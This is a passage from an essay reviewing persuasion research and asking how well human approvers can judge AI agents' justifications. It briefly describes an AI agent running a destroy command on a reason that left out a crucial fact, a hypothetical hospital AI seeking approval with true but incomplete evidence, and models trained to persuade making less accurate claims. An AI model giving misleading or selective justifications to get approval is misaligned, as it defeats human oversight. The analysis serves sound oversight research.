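Suppose a student believes the exam is 60% likely to raise graduates' salaries and rates higher salaries at +3. That argument contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to the student's attitude. If the student also thinks the exam is 90% likely to increase anxiety, and rates anxiety at −2, that argument contributes −1.8. The student finds the claim about anxiety more credible, but it would count as weak in a pretest because readers dislike what it predicts. Pretests can therefore class an accurate argument as weak or a fabricated one as strong.

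Areni and Lutz asked people to rate the likelihood and desirability of the consequences in Petty and Cacioppo's messages. The strong and weak arguments differed in desirability but not in likelihood, so they concluded that the standard materials had varied only desirability. If so, the involved students in the exam experiment may have been thinking about whether they wanted the exam's promised benefits, without examining whether the exam would produce them. Thinking of this kind offers little protection against false promises.

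*A Normative And Empirical Approach* tested this conclusion by applying standards from argumentation theory, the study of how people should support and criticise claims. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, examined nine strong and nine weak or very weak arguments for the exam. They identified the types of reasoning in each argument and answered critical questions for each type. For example, when an argument explained why grades rose, they asked whether another explanation was plausible. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted for or against the arguments, excluding neutral answers.

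| Answers about | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, favourable | 54.8% | 35.3% |
| Likelihood, unfavourable | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| Desirability, favourable | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Desirability, unfavourable | 0.0% | 10.7% |

The weak arguments were worse on both desirability and likelihood, but Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently noticed only the flaws in desirability. The judges also found some faults in the strong arguments. The Duke argument attributed the higher grades to harder work and better teaching, but the judges noted that students might have stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects.

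The same researchers then tested whether involved readers would notice flaws in likelihood if nothing else varied. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a proposal for an oral final exam, either at their own university the following year or at Leiden in about ten years. Every version claimed the same three benefits, but half the versions had a flaw in the support for each benefit. In one flawed argument, grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but that university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. In another, the evidence that the exam improved teachers came from a teacher.

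The planted flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, whether or not the exam would affect them. With only 30 people reading each kind of message, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The involvement manipulation was also weak, since the two groups' reported involvement differed significantly only on a one-sided test. The students' thoughts are more informative, because only two of the 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts they listed concerned the flaws.

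Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken then varied involvement, likelihood and desirability independently in one experiment (*Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, 2006). Messages with more desirable consequences were more persuasive, but better support for the likelihood of those consequences made no difference. Involvement did not alter either result. This is a second problem for the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that desirability should matter more to involved readers. One explanation is that noticing whether you want something takes so little effort that even uninvolved readers do it. Hustinx and colleagues suggest that flaws in the support for likelihood are harder to see.

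Some published experiments may make readers look more discerning than they are. In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020), Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders examined weak arguments that other researchers had used. Some described less attractive benefits than the strong arguments did, some described consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, and some described consequences the participants would not want, which made them in effect arguments against the proposal. Readers who are told that a proposal will do harm can reject it without detecting any error in reasoning. Their sensitivity to argument quality in such an experiment is therefore poor evidence that they would detect a bad inference in favour of something attractive.

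### What untrained readers notice

Readers without training can often notice poor support. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, had 235 people judge 30 claims about whether some consequence was desirable. An analogy, an authority or a further consequence supported each claim, and the researchers altered the arguments so that some violated a standard for their type of reasoning. The participants were sensitive to most, but not all, of the violations. According to Hornikx and colleagues, several other experiments have found that better evidence for a consequence increases agreement, though by less than making the consequence more desirable does.

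Interviews give a better idea of which questions people ask. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, asked 108 people to imagine applying for a job as a minister's speechwriter. Participants had to produce strong and weak arguments, rank others from strongest to weakest, and explain their judgements. All 24 participants in the group given appeals to authority considered the source's expertise, and 22 considered its trustworthiness. One participant, for example, was unconvinced by three famous footballers' support for nuclear energy because they did not specialise in the subject.

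The 22 people who judged arguments from good consequences are more like approvers, because a request to take an action usually describes the good it would do. All 22 considered whether the effect was desirable, and 20 considered whether the measure would achieve it. Only seven asked whether it was an efficient way to do so, and only six raised its costs or disadvantages. These people were judging arguments for an interviewer, so the figures indicate what people can do when prompted rather than what they do by habit. Even then, most did not ask what else the measure might cause, which may be the most important question about a risky action.

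People may also recognise that an argument is poor without acting on that judgement. Hornikx and colleagues gave 121 people in the Netherlands short arguments for policies such as subsidising eco-friendly washing machines. They varied the size of the benefit and the quality of the evidence for it. For example, the claim about lower water bills came from either a committee of the European Parliament or a washing-machine manufacturer. When participants rated the arguments on a seven-point scale, those with better evidence averaged 4.27 and those with worse evidence 3.95. Larger benefits also raised the ratings, from 4.00 to 4.22. But neither change significantly affected how far participants said they agreed with the policies. Only about five people judged each version on each measure, so the study may have missed a small effect on agreement. Still, an approver might approve an action even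 if they would give its justification a low mark when asked to grade it.

Readers' prior beliefs can affect their judgment of an argument more than its quality does. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025) reports experiments on arguments like those people post on social media. Participants reported their beliefs about eight claims and rated the quality of arguments about them. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with a participant's beliefs affected the ratings roughly three times as much as an argument's actual quality did. The pattern was the same when half the participants judged the arguments before stating their beliefs. The ratio would presumably differ with worse arguments or less contentious subjects. In a replication listed by FORRT, Deans-Browne and colleagues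 (2024) again found that people preferred arguments that matched their beliefs, but also that people rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and above appeals to authority.

### Convincing and wrong

Test readers can judge an argument only by what they know and notice. If it has a flaw they cannot see, they will have mostly favourable thoughts about it, and researchers will classify it as strong. An involved reader who knows no more than the test readers will probably react the same way. Thinking harder about such an argument makes acceptance more likely. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that being motivated to seek the truth "does not ensure that the person will come to the truth".

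Suppose an AI system managing a hospital's patient monitors asks a doctor for permission to raise the alarm threshold on all twenty wards. It reports that the change cut false alarms by 60% during a three-month trial on one ward, and that nurses there reached patients in real emergencies 40 seconds sooner. Response times stayed the same on similar wards with the old threshold, and no patient on the trial ward came to harm. All of this is true. The doctor reads the request carefully, sees that the benefits are worth having and that there was a comparison group, and approves the change. But the responses were faster because the trial ward had gained two nurses in the first week. On the other nineteen wards, the higher threshold will make some alarms sound too late.

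If the justification mentions the extra nurses, a careful reader has a chance of spotting the problem, although hardly any of the Nijmegen students remarked on a similar one. If it leaves them out, the doctor can't find the mistake by thinking harder about the text and would have to check the ward's staffing. Similarly, in Grigorev's case, using the destroy command may well have been "cleaner and simpler", but the agent's reason left out the fact that mattered, which was in an old file.

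A little arithmetic shows when sensitivity to argument quality helps. Suppose attentive doctors approve 80% of proposals that come with a convincing justification and 20% of the rest, whether or not the proposals are right. Their sensitivity is 60 percentage points. Suppose also that 90% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones have convincing justifications. The doctors will then approve 74% of the right proposals (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20) and 38% of the wrong ones (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20), a difference of 36 points. In general, if approvers go only by how convincing a justification is:

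approval of right proposals − approval of wrong proposals = sensitivity × (share of right proposals with convincing justifications − share of wrong proposals with convincing justifications)

Here that is 60 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 36. If the system can justify its wrong proposals as convincingly as its right ones, the term in parentheses is zero, and the doctors will approve 74% of both, though they read just as carefully as before. Greater involvement could raise their sensitivity, but it would not help them tell right proposals from wrong ones unless it also led them to look for evidence outside the justification.

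In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people solve problems with help from AI systems about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the systems' recommendations, whether right or wrong. The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

That experiment predates current AI agents, but newer systems' explanations may have a similar effect. The students in *Think Before You Accept* who repeated the rationale supplied with a flawed suggestion may have found it convincing, or may have accepted the suggestion for another reason.

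## Telling arguments from cues

Six reasons for a proposal often persuade people more than two do. This may be because each extra reason strengthens the case, or because six looks like a lot. The University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management describes a study in which people imagined being jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side of a trial. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the guiltier they judged the defendant, and extra arguments from the defence had the opposite effect. Jurors would respond this way if they weighed every argument and the arguments were reasonably good, but also if they noticed only which side gave more of them.

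Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, call the second group's rule "length implies strength". They note that argument quality should have little effect on people who follow it, because detecting differences in quality often requires assessing the content carefully.

### Six reasons or two

In the first of her 1980 experiments, Chaiken varied the number of arguments and the appeal of the speaker. The 183 University of Massachusetts students in her analysis believed they would return for a second session to discuss a topic they had drawn by lot, either sleeping less or switching the university from semesters to trimesters. Each student then read an interview in which the speaker, an administrator, argued for one of these changes. Some read about the topic they expected to discuss, which gave them a reason to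 form a sound opinion on it. The rest read about the other topic.

Early in the interview, the administrator described undergraduates either as responsible and mature or as irresponsible and immature. He then gave either two or six arguments. Chaiken chose the two at random from the six, so the longer interviews contained more arguments but not, on average, better ones. The table shows how far each group moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic. The last two columns are calculated as if the groups were equal in size.

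| Topic the students expected to discuss | Likable, six | Likable, two | Unlikable, six | Unlikable, two | Effect of extra arguments | Effect of likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different topic | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.39 |
| The interview's topic | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 | 1.70 | 0.62 |

The extra arguments had a significant effect only among students who expected to discuss the interview's topic, and likability had a significant effect only among the others. The experiment did not establish that involvement changed either effect, although the results look like the pattern that both persuasion models predict. The two interactions that would have shown such a change had p-values of 0.24 and 0.25, and Chaiken acknowledged that the differences were statistically weak. The effect of the extra arguments was about 0.88 points larger among the involved students, but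 given the p-value, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 2.3.

When the administrator gave six arguments, the involved students agreed with him slightly more if he had insulted them. When he gave only two, his likability made a difference of 1.72 points, more than it made among the less involved students. The three-way interaction did not reach significance, so this contrast may be due to chance. But to explain a puzzling result in her second experiment, Chaiken suggested that involved people who receive only one argument may find it too little to judge by and consider the speaker as well. An approver who cares about the outcome but receives little justification might do the same.

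Her other measures were better evidence that involved students were thinking about the arguments. They spent longer reading the interview than less involved students did and recalled more of its arguments (2.40 on average, against 1.98). Their opinions also correlated more strongly with the number of favourable thoughts they listed about the message (0.41, against 0.20). About ten days later, someone claiming to run a campus opinion survey telephoned the students and asked for their views again. The involved students had largely kept their new opinions. Among less involved students who had read the likable administrator, the initial change had shrunk by over a third, from 2.59 points to 1.65.

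It is less clear which cue influenced the less involved students. They saw the administrator who praised undergraduates as more expert, more trustworthy and nicer. In a regression analysis, his perceived expertise predicted their opinions, but his perceived attractiveness did not. They may therefore have agreed with him mostly because he seemed competent, rather than because he seemed pleasant.

In the second experiment, Chaiken gave 80 students at the University of Toronto a speech in favour of a trimester system that would begin in either 1981 or 1985. The speech came from either a likable speaker with one argument or an unlikable speaker with five. Students who expected the change in 1985 moved 4.68 points towards the likable speaker's position, but only 2.18 towards the unlikable speaker's. Those who expected it in 1981 moved 2.78 and 3.73 points respectively, a difference that was not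 significant.

This time the interaction was significant (F = 4.30, p < 0.05), so relevance changed which message worked better. However, the speaker's likability and the number of arguments varied together, so relevance could have increased the effect of the arguments, reduced the effect of likability, or both.

### Counting reasons

A more basic objection to both experiments is that people can count reasons without assessing any of them. Chaiken took a response to the number of arguments as a sign of systematic processing, but her involved students might only have paid more attention to how much the administrator had to say. Her theory later allowed for this. According to Kruglanski and Thompson, the 1989 version of the heuristic-systematic model holds that personal relevance can make people search harder for cues as well as for arguments.

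The students' thoughts are some evidence against this objection, but they don't rule it out. Students who were only counting the reasons would have had no particular need to form favourable thoughts about the content. However, a correlation between thoughts and opinions could also arise if students who already agreed found it easier to list good points. To separate these explanations, a study would need messages in which the extra reasons are bad.

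Petty and Cacioppo ran such an experiment in 1984, in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese guide to the study, describes how 168 students read a proposal for a comprehensive exam that would begin either the next year or in ten years. The proposal contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. The students then rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

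Students who expected the exam in ten years responded to the number of arguments but not to their quality. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that such readers follow a simple and not unreasonable rule that more is better. Students who expected the exam the next year responded to quality, agreeing more after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak arguments than after three. Someone who only counts arguments has no reason to agree less after reading more of them, so this drop in agreement is much better evidence that readers weighed the arguments than anything in Chaiken's results.

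It also shows why an experiment that varies only the number of arguments is hard to interpret. People who count arguments agree more with a longer message whether the arguments are good or bad, while people who weigh them agree more only if the arguments are good, and agree less if they are bad. If a researcher averages over good and bad arguments, the number may seem to have no effect on involved readers, because the rise and the fall in their agreement roughly cancel out.

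The number of arguments swayed the less involved students in the 1984 study, but in Chaiken's first experiment the corresponding effect was only 0.82 points and not significant. The difference could be due to chance or to competition from other cues, since readers probably notice a speaker who has just praised or insulted them more than they notice the length of the interview.

The weak arguments in 1984 were also unusually bad. *Top 10 Reasons* quotes one that likened requiring the exam of graduate students but not undergraduates to racial discrimination. One of the strong arguments was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. *Top 10 Reasons* objects that comparing strong arguments with specious ones does not show what happens when someone adds mildly strong arguments to very strong ones. People asking for approval probably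 do that more often than they give nine specious arguments in a row.

Later evidence supports part of the 1984 result. In an experiment that also used a proposal for comprehensive exams and varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately, adding weak arguments made a message less persuasive. Readers seemed to combine their favourable and unfavourable thoughts, so a poor argument could offset some of the effect of the good ones.

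Results are less clear when all the arguments are only moderately good. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports an attempt to strengthen involvement by letting students vote on their own final examination questions. Students received three or nine arguments, which turned out to be of moderate quality, and neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect. Involved readers who weigh the arguments might well be persuaded little more by nine moderate ones than by three. But uninvolved readers who follow the "more is better" rule should still have found nine more persuasive, so the result does not support the explanation that they count arguments.

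### One process instead of two

In the 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo treated the number of reasons as a cue and their quality as a matter of argument. Kruglanski and Thompson argued in 1999 that this division does not reflect a real difference in how people are persuaded. They called their alternative the "unimodel" because it describes a single process of drawing conclusions from evidence.

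The theory's first premise is that information counts as evidence only if a person already holds a belief that connects it to the conclusion. This belief usually has the form "if this, then that", and the connection may be probable rather than certain. The second premise is that arguments and cues both work this way. Kruglanski and Thompson illustrate this with an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, who says that household appliances containing freon destroy the ozone layer and that the law should therefore prohibit using freon in them.

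| Step | Persuasion by an argument | Persuasion by a cue |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader already believes | If something thins the ozone layer, the law should prohibit it | If an expert offers an opinion, it is valid |
| Evidence from the message | The use of freon thins the ozone layer | Dr Smith is an expert |
| Conclusion | The law should prohibit the use of freon | Dr Smith is right that the law should prohibit it |

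Someone who accepts the first line in the middle column will find the claim about ozone persuasive. Someone who doesn't care about the ozone layer but trusts experts can reach the same conclusion from the right-hand column. They rely on different information, but both reason from an existing belief and a piece of evidence. The "length implies strength" rule works the same way, with the belief that a proposal with many reasons behind it is probably right and the evidence that this proposal has nine.

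The third premise is that some evidence is harder to use, whatever its subject. It can be long, complicated, buried in detail, or dependent on a belief the reader has to search their memory for. An argument can be short and obvious, and information about a source can run to several pages. The fourth premise is that difficult evidence takes motivation and mental capacity to use, so people who lack either will respond only to evidence that is easy to use.

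These premises suggest a different explanation for the classic experiments. In the 1981 exam experiment, for example, a brief description conveyed the source's expertise, while the arguments took up most of a recorded speech. Involvement may have made students more willing to work through the long, difficult part of the message. That part happened to consist of arguments, so researchers concluded that involvement increases the influence of arguments in particular.

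Kruglanski and Thompson compare arguments and cues to two forms of the painkiller Tylenol. A caplet may contain a larger dose than a tablet, but if the doses are equal, the form doesn't matter. Similarly, if a cue and an argument are equally relevant, difficult and noticeable, involvement should affect them equally.

To test this, they replaced the usual brief label for the source with a long description of the source's background. The source's expertise then influenced people with a personal stake in the issue more than people without one, the reverse of the usual result. Distraction reduced this influence, as the two-route models predict it would for arguments. In another experiment, the message began with a few brief arguments, followed by longer ones. The brief arguments had more effect on people with little at stake.

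These results are a serious problem for the claim that involvement makes people attend less to who is speaking. They are weaker evidence that there is only one process. Two processes could respond to involvement in the same way, and no experiment can make a CV and an argument alike in every respect except their subject. The one-process theory also predicts no difference when difficulty is equal, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

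### Several roles for one variable

Petty had already made the main reply in 1994, in a passage that Kruglanski and Thompson summarise. The third postulate in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* allows one variable to play several roles, so the model does not permanently assign source information to one route. Petty linked these roles to how much someone is thinking. In an advertisement for a beauty product, an attractive person's looks can be a simple cue for someone who is hardly thinking. The same looks may be evidence that the product works for someone thinking hard, and a reason to read the advertisement more closely for someone in between.

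On this view, a person who studies two pages of credentials and is impressed by them has examined information that bears on the merits, even though it concerns the source, and so has not taken the peripheral route. Two-route theorists can therefore accept the experiments with lengthy credentials. The model also never required cues to be simple. The student who guesses from the pattern of earlier exam answers, for example, uses a complex cue.

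The drawback of this reply is that researchers can no longer predict whether a piece of information should gain or lose influence as involvement rises just from knowing that it concerns the source. They need another way to determine which role it is playing. Varying argument quality at the same time helps with part of this problem. If an impressive source makes people think more, agreement should rise when the arguments are strong and fall when they are weak. Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher found this pattern in 1983 when they varied how socially attractive a message's author seemed.

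An impressive source should raise agreement with both strong and weak arguments if people use it as a cue, treat it as evidence, or view the arguments too favourably because of it. Ratings of agreement cannot show which of these happened. A list of people's thoughts might, by showing whether they thought about the credentials, the arguments or neither. But the razor experiment showed that such lists can miss a difference that ratings detect.

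Kruglanski and Thompson describe three outcomes that the heuristic-systematic model allows when people examine a message and also follow a rule such as "experts know best". The arguments may contradict the rule and reduce its influence, the rule may affect how people interpret the arguments, or their effects may add up. Most experiments at the time had found the first outcome. Chaiken and her colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the standard design, because the arguments and the cue conflict in half of its groups, which receive either weak arguments from an expert or strong ones from a non-expert.

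In ordinary requests, arguments and cues may support the same conclusion more often. An approver might receive a plausible reason from a system with a good record, and the record would add to the reason's influence or make its flaws harder to see. Involvement can even increase reliance on a source. In a 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues, cited by Kruglanski and Thompson, people high in "certainty orientation" (a tendency to stay with what is familiar rather than try to resolve uncertainty) were more influenced by the source's expertise when personal relevance was high.

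The two sides may also be closer than their names suggest. Petty proposed several reasons why a cue loses influence when people think hard: they may have forgotten it before giving their opinion, the arguments may have outweighed it, or they may have decided that it was not very relevant to the question. In the last explanation, people judge both arguments and cues by their relevance, which is close to what Kruglanski and Thompson propose.

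### A one-line reason and a long list of credentials

The theories still make different predictions about some requests. Suppose an AI agent asks permission to delete a folder of customer records. It gives a one-line reason, which might be good ("these are exact copies of files in the archive") or poor ("the folder's name doesn't match the others"). It also supplies two pages about its performance in tests and on earlier jobs, with impressive headings that the details may or may not support.

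| Information | Two-route models | Single-process theory |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the one-line reason | Should matter more as involvement rises, because involved people examine reasons | Should matter even at low involvement, because one line is easy to assess |
| Details of the credentials | Should matter relatively less as involvement rises, unless approvers treat them as evidence about the deletion | Should matter more as involvement rises, because they take effort to read |

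The length of the credentials is separate from their content. On either view, an approver who is barely paying attention could be reassured by seeing two full pages, but only someone who reads them could discover that the agent's earlier jobs had nothing to do with deleting files.

Research on everyday requests suggests that people do not assess a one-line reason just because it is easy to assess. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. For small requests, 93% agreed after an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), 94% after a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and 60% after none. For large requests, 24% agreed after an empty reason, 42% after a real one and 24% after none, although the advantage of the real reason was not quite significant.

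For small favours, then, people seem to have responded to being given a reason, not to its content. This fits poorly with the prediction that people respond to the quality of easy information even when little is at stake. The single-process theory can explain this if people relied on an even simpler belief, such as "if someone gives a reason, let them go first". But this makes the theory flexible in much the same way as the idea that one variable can play several roles.

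Cues can nevertheless be evidence, as the single-process theory holds, and experiments on approvals could easily miss this. Suppose a careful approver ignores the agent's reason, reads its record and finds that it has deleted the right files in all 400 similar jobs. By the usual measure, this person would seem insensitive to argument quality, because they would also have approved if the reason had been worse. Yet the record may be better evidence than the reason. In the hospital example, a history of misleading requests from the same system might have prompted the doctor to check the ward's staffing.

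Relying on a record in this way is still deference, and it works only if the record covers similar cases. A test of approvers would therefore need to vary the quality of the reason and the quality of the record separately. It would also help to vary the length of each, since a short reason beside a long record would create the opposite of the imbalance that Kruglanski and Thompson found in the standard experiments.

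### Length and claims in AI-written text

The "length implies strength" rule presumably appeals to people partly because of their experience with human writers. A person usually needs some knowledge and effort to produce nine reasons, so a long case can be a sign that its author knows the subject. A language model can produce nine reasons almost as easily as three, so the length of its case is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

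People seem to respond to length anyway. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how confident people were in language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When the models gave their usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A person following the rule would do much the same, although readers may also have believed that the extra text contained better reasons.

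The same researchers found a partial remedy. They reworded the explanations to reflect the confidence measured inside the model. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The new wording gave readers a cue that was related to accuracy, so they could judge better without examining the reasoning more closely.

The number of factual claims also appears to matter in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training the models to persuade increased their effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions by as much as 27%. These methods worked largely by getting the models to give more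 information. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

The experiments do not show whether people were counting claims or weighing them. A person who weighed each claim carefully, but could not check it during the conversation, would also find ten relevant facts more convincing than three. Many false claims would count as strong arguments by Petty and Cacioppo's definition. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need something like the 1984 design, varying the number of claims, whether the claims are recognisably good or bad, and how much readers have at stake.

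More arguments can also make people wary. Rinaldo's *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard* draws on a 2025 paper by Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala, which found that giving many arguments makes a person seem both more expert and more intent on persuading. Seeming expert should encourage agreement, but seeming intent on persuading may encourage resistance, so the number of arguments can act as two opposing cues. An AI agent asking to complete a routine task may not seem to be trying to persuade anyone, in which case a long justification could make it seem more expert without arousing suspicion.

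An organisation could respond by limiting each request to the system's best reason. Approvers could then no longer judge a request by its number of reasons, and a single reason would be easier to assess. But the limit could remove information they need, such as the fact that the trial ward had gained two nurses.

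## Kinds of involvement and whose stakes they are

The involved students in Chaiken's first experiment expected to discuss the topic, while those in her second expected to live with the proposed change. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, argued that the two situations engage different motives, and that how people respond to arguments depends on why they care. An approver may have one of these motives, several or none, regardless of how much harm the proposed action could do.

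### Outcomes, values and impressions

Johnson and Eagly define involvement as the motivation that arises when an issue brings to mind an attitude connected with a person's view of themselves. They distinguish three kinds by which part of that self-view is at issue.

Outcome-relevant involvement concerns people's ability to get results they want, as when students hear that they may have to pass a comprehensive exam next year. Johnson and Eagly understand outcomes narrowly, as explicit personal goals that people expect to reach fairly soon and mainly through their own efforts.

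Value-relevant involvement concerns the lasting principles by which people define themselves. A lifelong opponent of the death penalty who reads an argument for it is involved in this way, even if nobody they know will ever stand trial. The idea comes from Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Sherif and their colleagues. Their social judgement theory divides the possible opinions on an issue into those a person accepts, those they reject and those they are undecided about. Highly involved people reject a wide range of opinions and are undecided about very few. A message that argues against their position will probably fall within the range they reject, and they are likely to judge it unfair.

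Impression-relevant involvement concerns how an opinion will look to other people. In 1960, Philip Zimbardo told some participants that their opinions would reveal a great deal about them, and others that their opinions would reveal nothing. Chaiken's first experiment belongs to this type. Johnson and Eagly expected people in this position to read attentively to sound informed, but to avoid strong commitments. A moderate opinion is easier to defend before an audience whose views they do not know.

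### What 38 studies found

Johnson and Eagly searched for studies that compared more and less involved people's responses to a persuasive message, and found 38 that met their criteria. To put the results on a common scale, they calculated d for each study:

d = (mean agreement of highly involved people − mean agreement of less involved people) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

A negative d means that involved people were less persuaded. For example, if agreement on a nine-point scale has a standard deviation of two points, a d of −0.48 means that involved people scored about one point lower on average. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 68% of less involved people would agree more than the average involved person.

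The table gives the average d for each kind of involvement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The numbers of studies add up to 40 because two studies manipulated both outcome-relevant and impression-relevant involvement.

| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 (−0.57 to −0.40) | −0.28 (−0.42 to −0.14) | −0.58 (−0.71 to −0.45) |
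| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.43) | −0.26 (−0.39 to −0.14) |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 (−0.33 to −0.01) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.02) | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.11) |

People whose values were engaged resisted persuasion, but less so when the arguments were strong. Outcome-relevant involvement had almost no average effect, because it made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. People concerned about the impression they would make were slightly harder to persuade regardless of argument quality, but this result is tentative because it comes from only five studies.

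These figures compare people who differ in involvement, whereas sensitivity to argument quality compares responses to strong and weak arguments. A subtraction connects the two:

change in sensitivity = d with strong arguments − d with weak arguments

The 1981 exam experiment shows why this works. Relevance raised agreement with strong arguments by 0.485 and lowered agreement with weak ones by 0.285. These changes add up to 0.77, which is also the difference in sensitivity between the next-year and ten-year groups. The same subtraction applied to the meta-analysis gives an increase in sensitivity of 0.57 standard deviations for outcome-relevant involvement, 0.30 for value-relevant involvement and no increase for impression-relevant involvement.

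The figure of 0.30 suggests that people defending their values still notice argument quality somewhat, but it is less trustworthy than the figure for outcomes. Most studies of outcome-relevant involvement gave strong arguments to some participants and weak arguments to others. Studies of value-relevant involvement generally did not, so Johnson and Eagly had 182 undergraduates rate the arguments on a 15-point scale and sorted the studies by the ratings. The comparison of strong and weak arguments is therefore between different experiments, often on different issues. The "weak" arguments about values were also not very weak, averaging 7.93, close to the middle of the scale, compared with 6.86 in studies of outcome-relevant involvement.

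Results varied more across the studies of outcome-relevant involvement than chance would explain. For strong arguments, one unusual study accounted for most of the variation, and without it the average rose to 0.41. In that study, Akiva Liberman asked students about essay exams, and Johnson and Eagly suggest that the students' own experience of such exams may have outweighed any argument. For weak arguments, Johnson and Eagly had to remove four of the 17 results before the rest were consistent. The evidence that personal relevance makes people reject bad arguments is therefore less certain than the evidence that it makes them accept good ones, although an approver most needs to reject bad ones.

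Johnson and Eagly offer a possible reason for the difference. A strong argument gives a careful reader grounds for changing their mind, but a weak one may only leave the reader undecided and waiting for better information. On an attitude scale, an undecided person looks much like someone who has not read carefully. An undecided approver can hold back an action that needs explicit permission, but in the mode Grigorev was using, the agent would go ahead unless he stopped it.

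### The Ohio State difference

Looking for the source of the disagreement, Johnson and Eagly noticed that the predicted pattern appeared mainly in studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues. Outside that group, a study by Leippe and Elkin produced even larger effects. Because Leippe, like Petty and Cacioppo, had received a doctorate from Ohio State University in the late 1970s, Johnson and Eagly labelled all these studies the work of "Ohio State researchers", though they did not suggest that training there caused the results. Reclassifying or excluding Leippe and Elkin's study made little difference.

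| Researchers | Effect of involvement, strong arguments | Effect of involvement, weak arguments | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | 0.56 (0.38 to 0.73) | −0.58 (−0.76 to −0.39) | 1.14 |
| Others | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.01 (−0.16 to 0.18) | 0.13 |

The last column again comes from subtraction. In the Ohio State studies, a personal stake increased sensitivity to argument quality by more than one standard deviation, while in the other studies the increase was close to zero. An experiment with four equal groups would need about 100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the larger increase, and about 7,400 for the smaller one.

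Johnson and Eagly could check two explanations. The undergraduates' ratings did not show that the Ohio State researchers had used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments. Nor had the other researchers clearly chosen more familiar issues. Of the 20 studies of outcome-relevant involvement, 15 used issues that participants knew little or nothing about. The Ohio State group had conducted two of the remaining five, and other researchers three.

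They could not check several other explanations. The original participants might have perceived the arguments differently from the undergraduates who rated them years later. The Ohio State researchers might have been better at making students feel involved, even with nearly identical procedures, but 40% of the studies had not measured this. The Ohio State researchers might also have been less willing to publish weak results because they were more committed to the theory.

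These explanations have different implications for approvals. If the Ohio State researchers were better at making the issue feel personal, a large effect is possible when people believe that something will happen to them. If they left weaker results unpublished, the true effect is smaller than their studies suggest. Researchers outside the group also later failed to replicate the razor experiment, but some participants had missed what was at stake, so these failures do not establish which explanation is right.

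Johnson and Eagly warned that they were not testing the elaboration likelihood model. To test it, they would have measured the difference between responses to strong and weak arguments at each level of involvement, which Petty and Cacioppo considered more important to the theory. Their warning is fair for the separate figures for strong and weak arguments, but the change in sensitivity is the same however a researcher arranges the comparison, and the model predicts that change. The 0.13 increase in sensitivity in the other laboratories is therefore a problem for the model too, unless their participants did not feel involved.

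### One kind of involvement or three

The elaboration likelihood model can explain resistance to persuasion without a separate kind of involvement. It allows for biased thinking, and people who care about an issue because of their values usually have firm opinions and plenty of knowledge to defend them. Johnson and Eagly acknowledged this possibility in a footnote. Petty and Cacioppo made a similar argument in their 1990 reply, which defended a single concept of involvement. They argued that personal relevance of any kind makes people think more, and that other factors determine whether the thinking is biased. Johnson and Eagly responded the same year and kept their three kinds of involvement.

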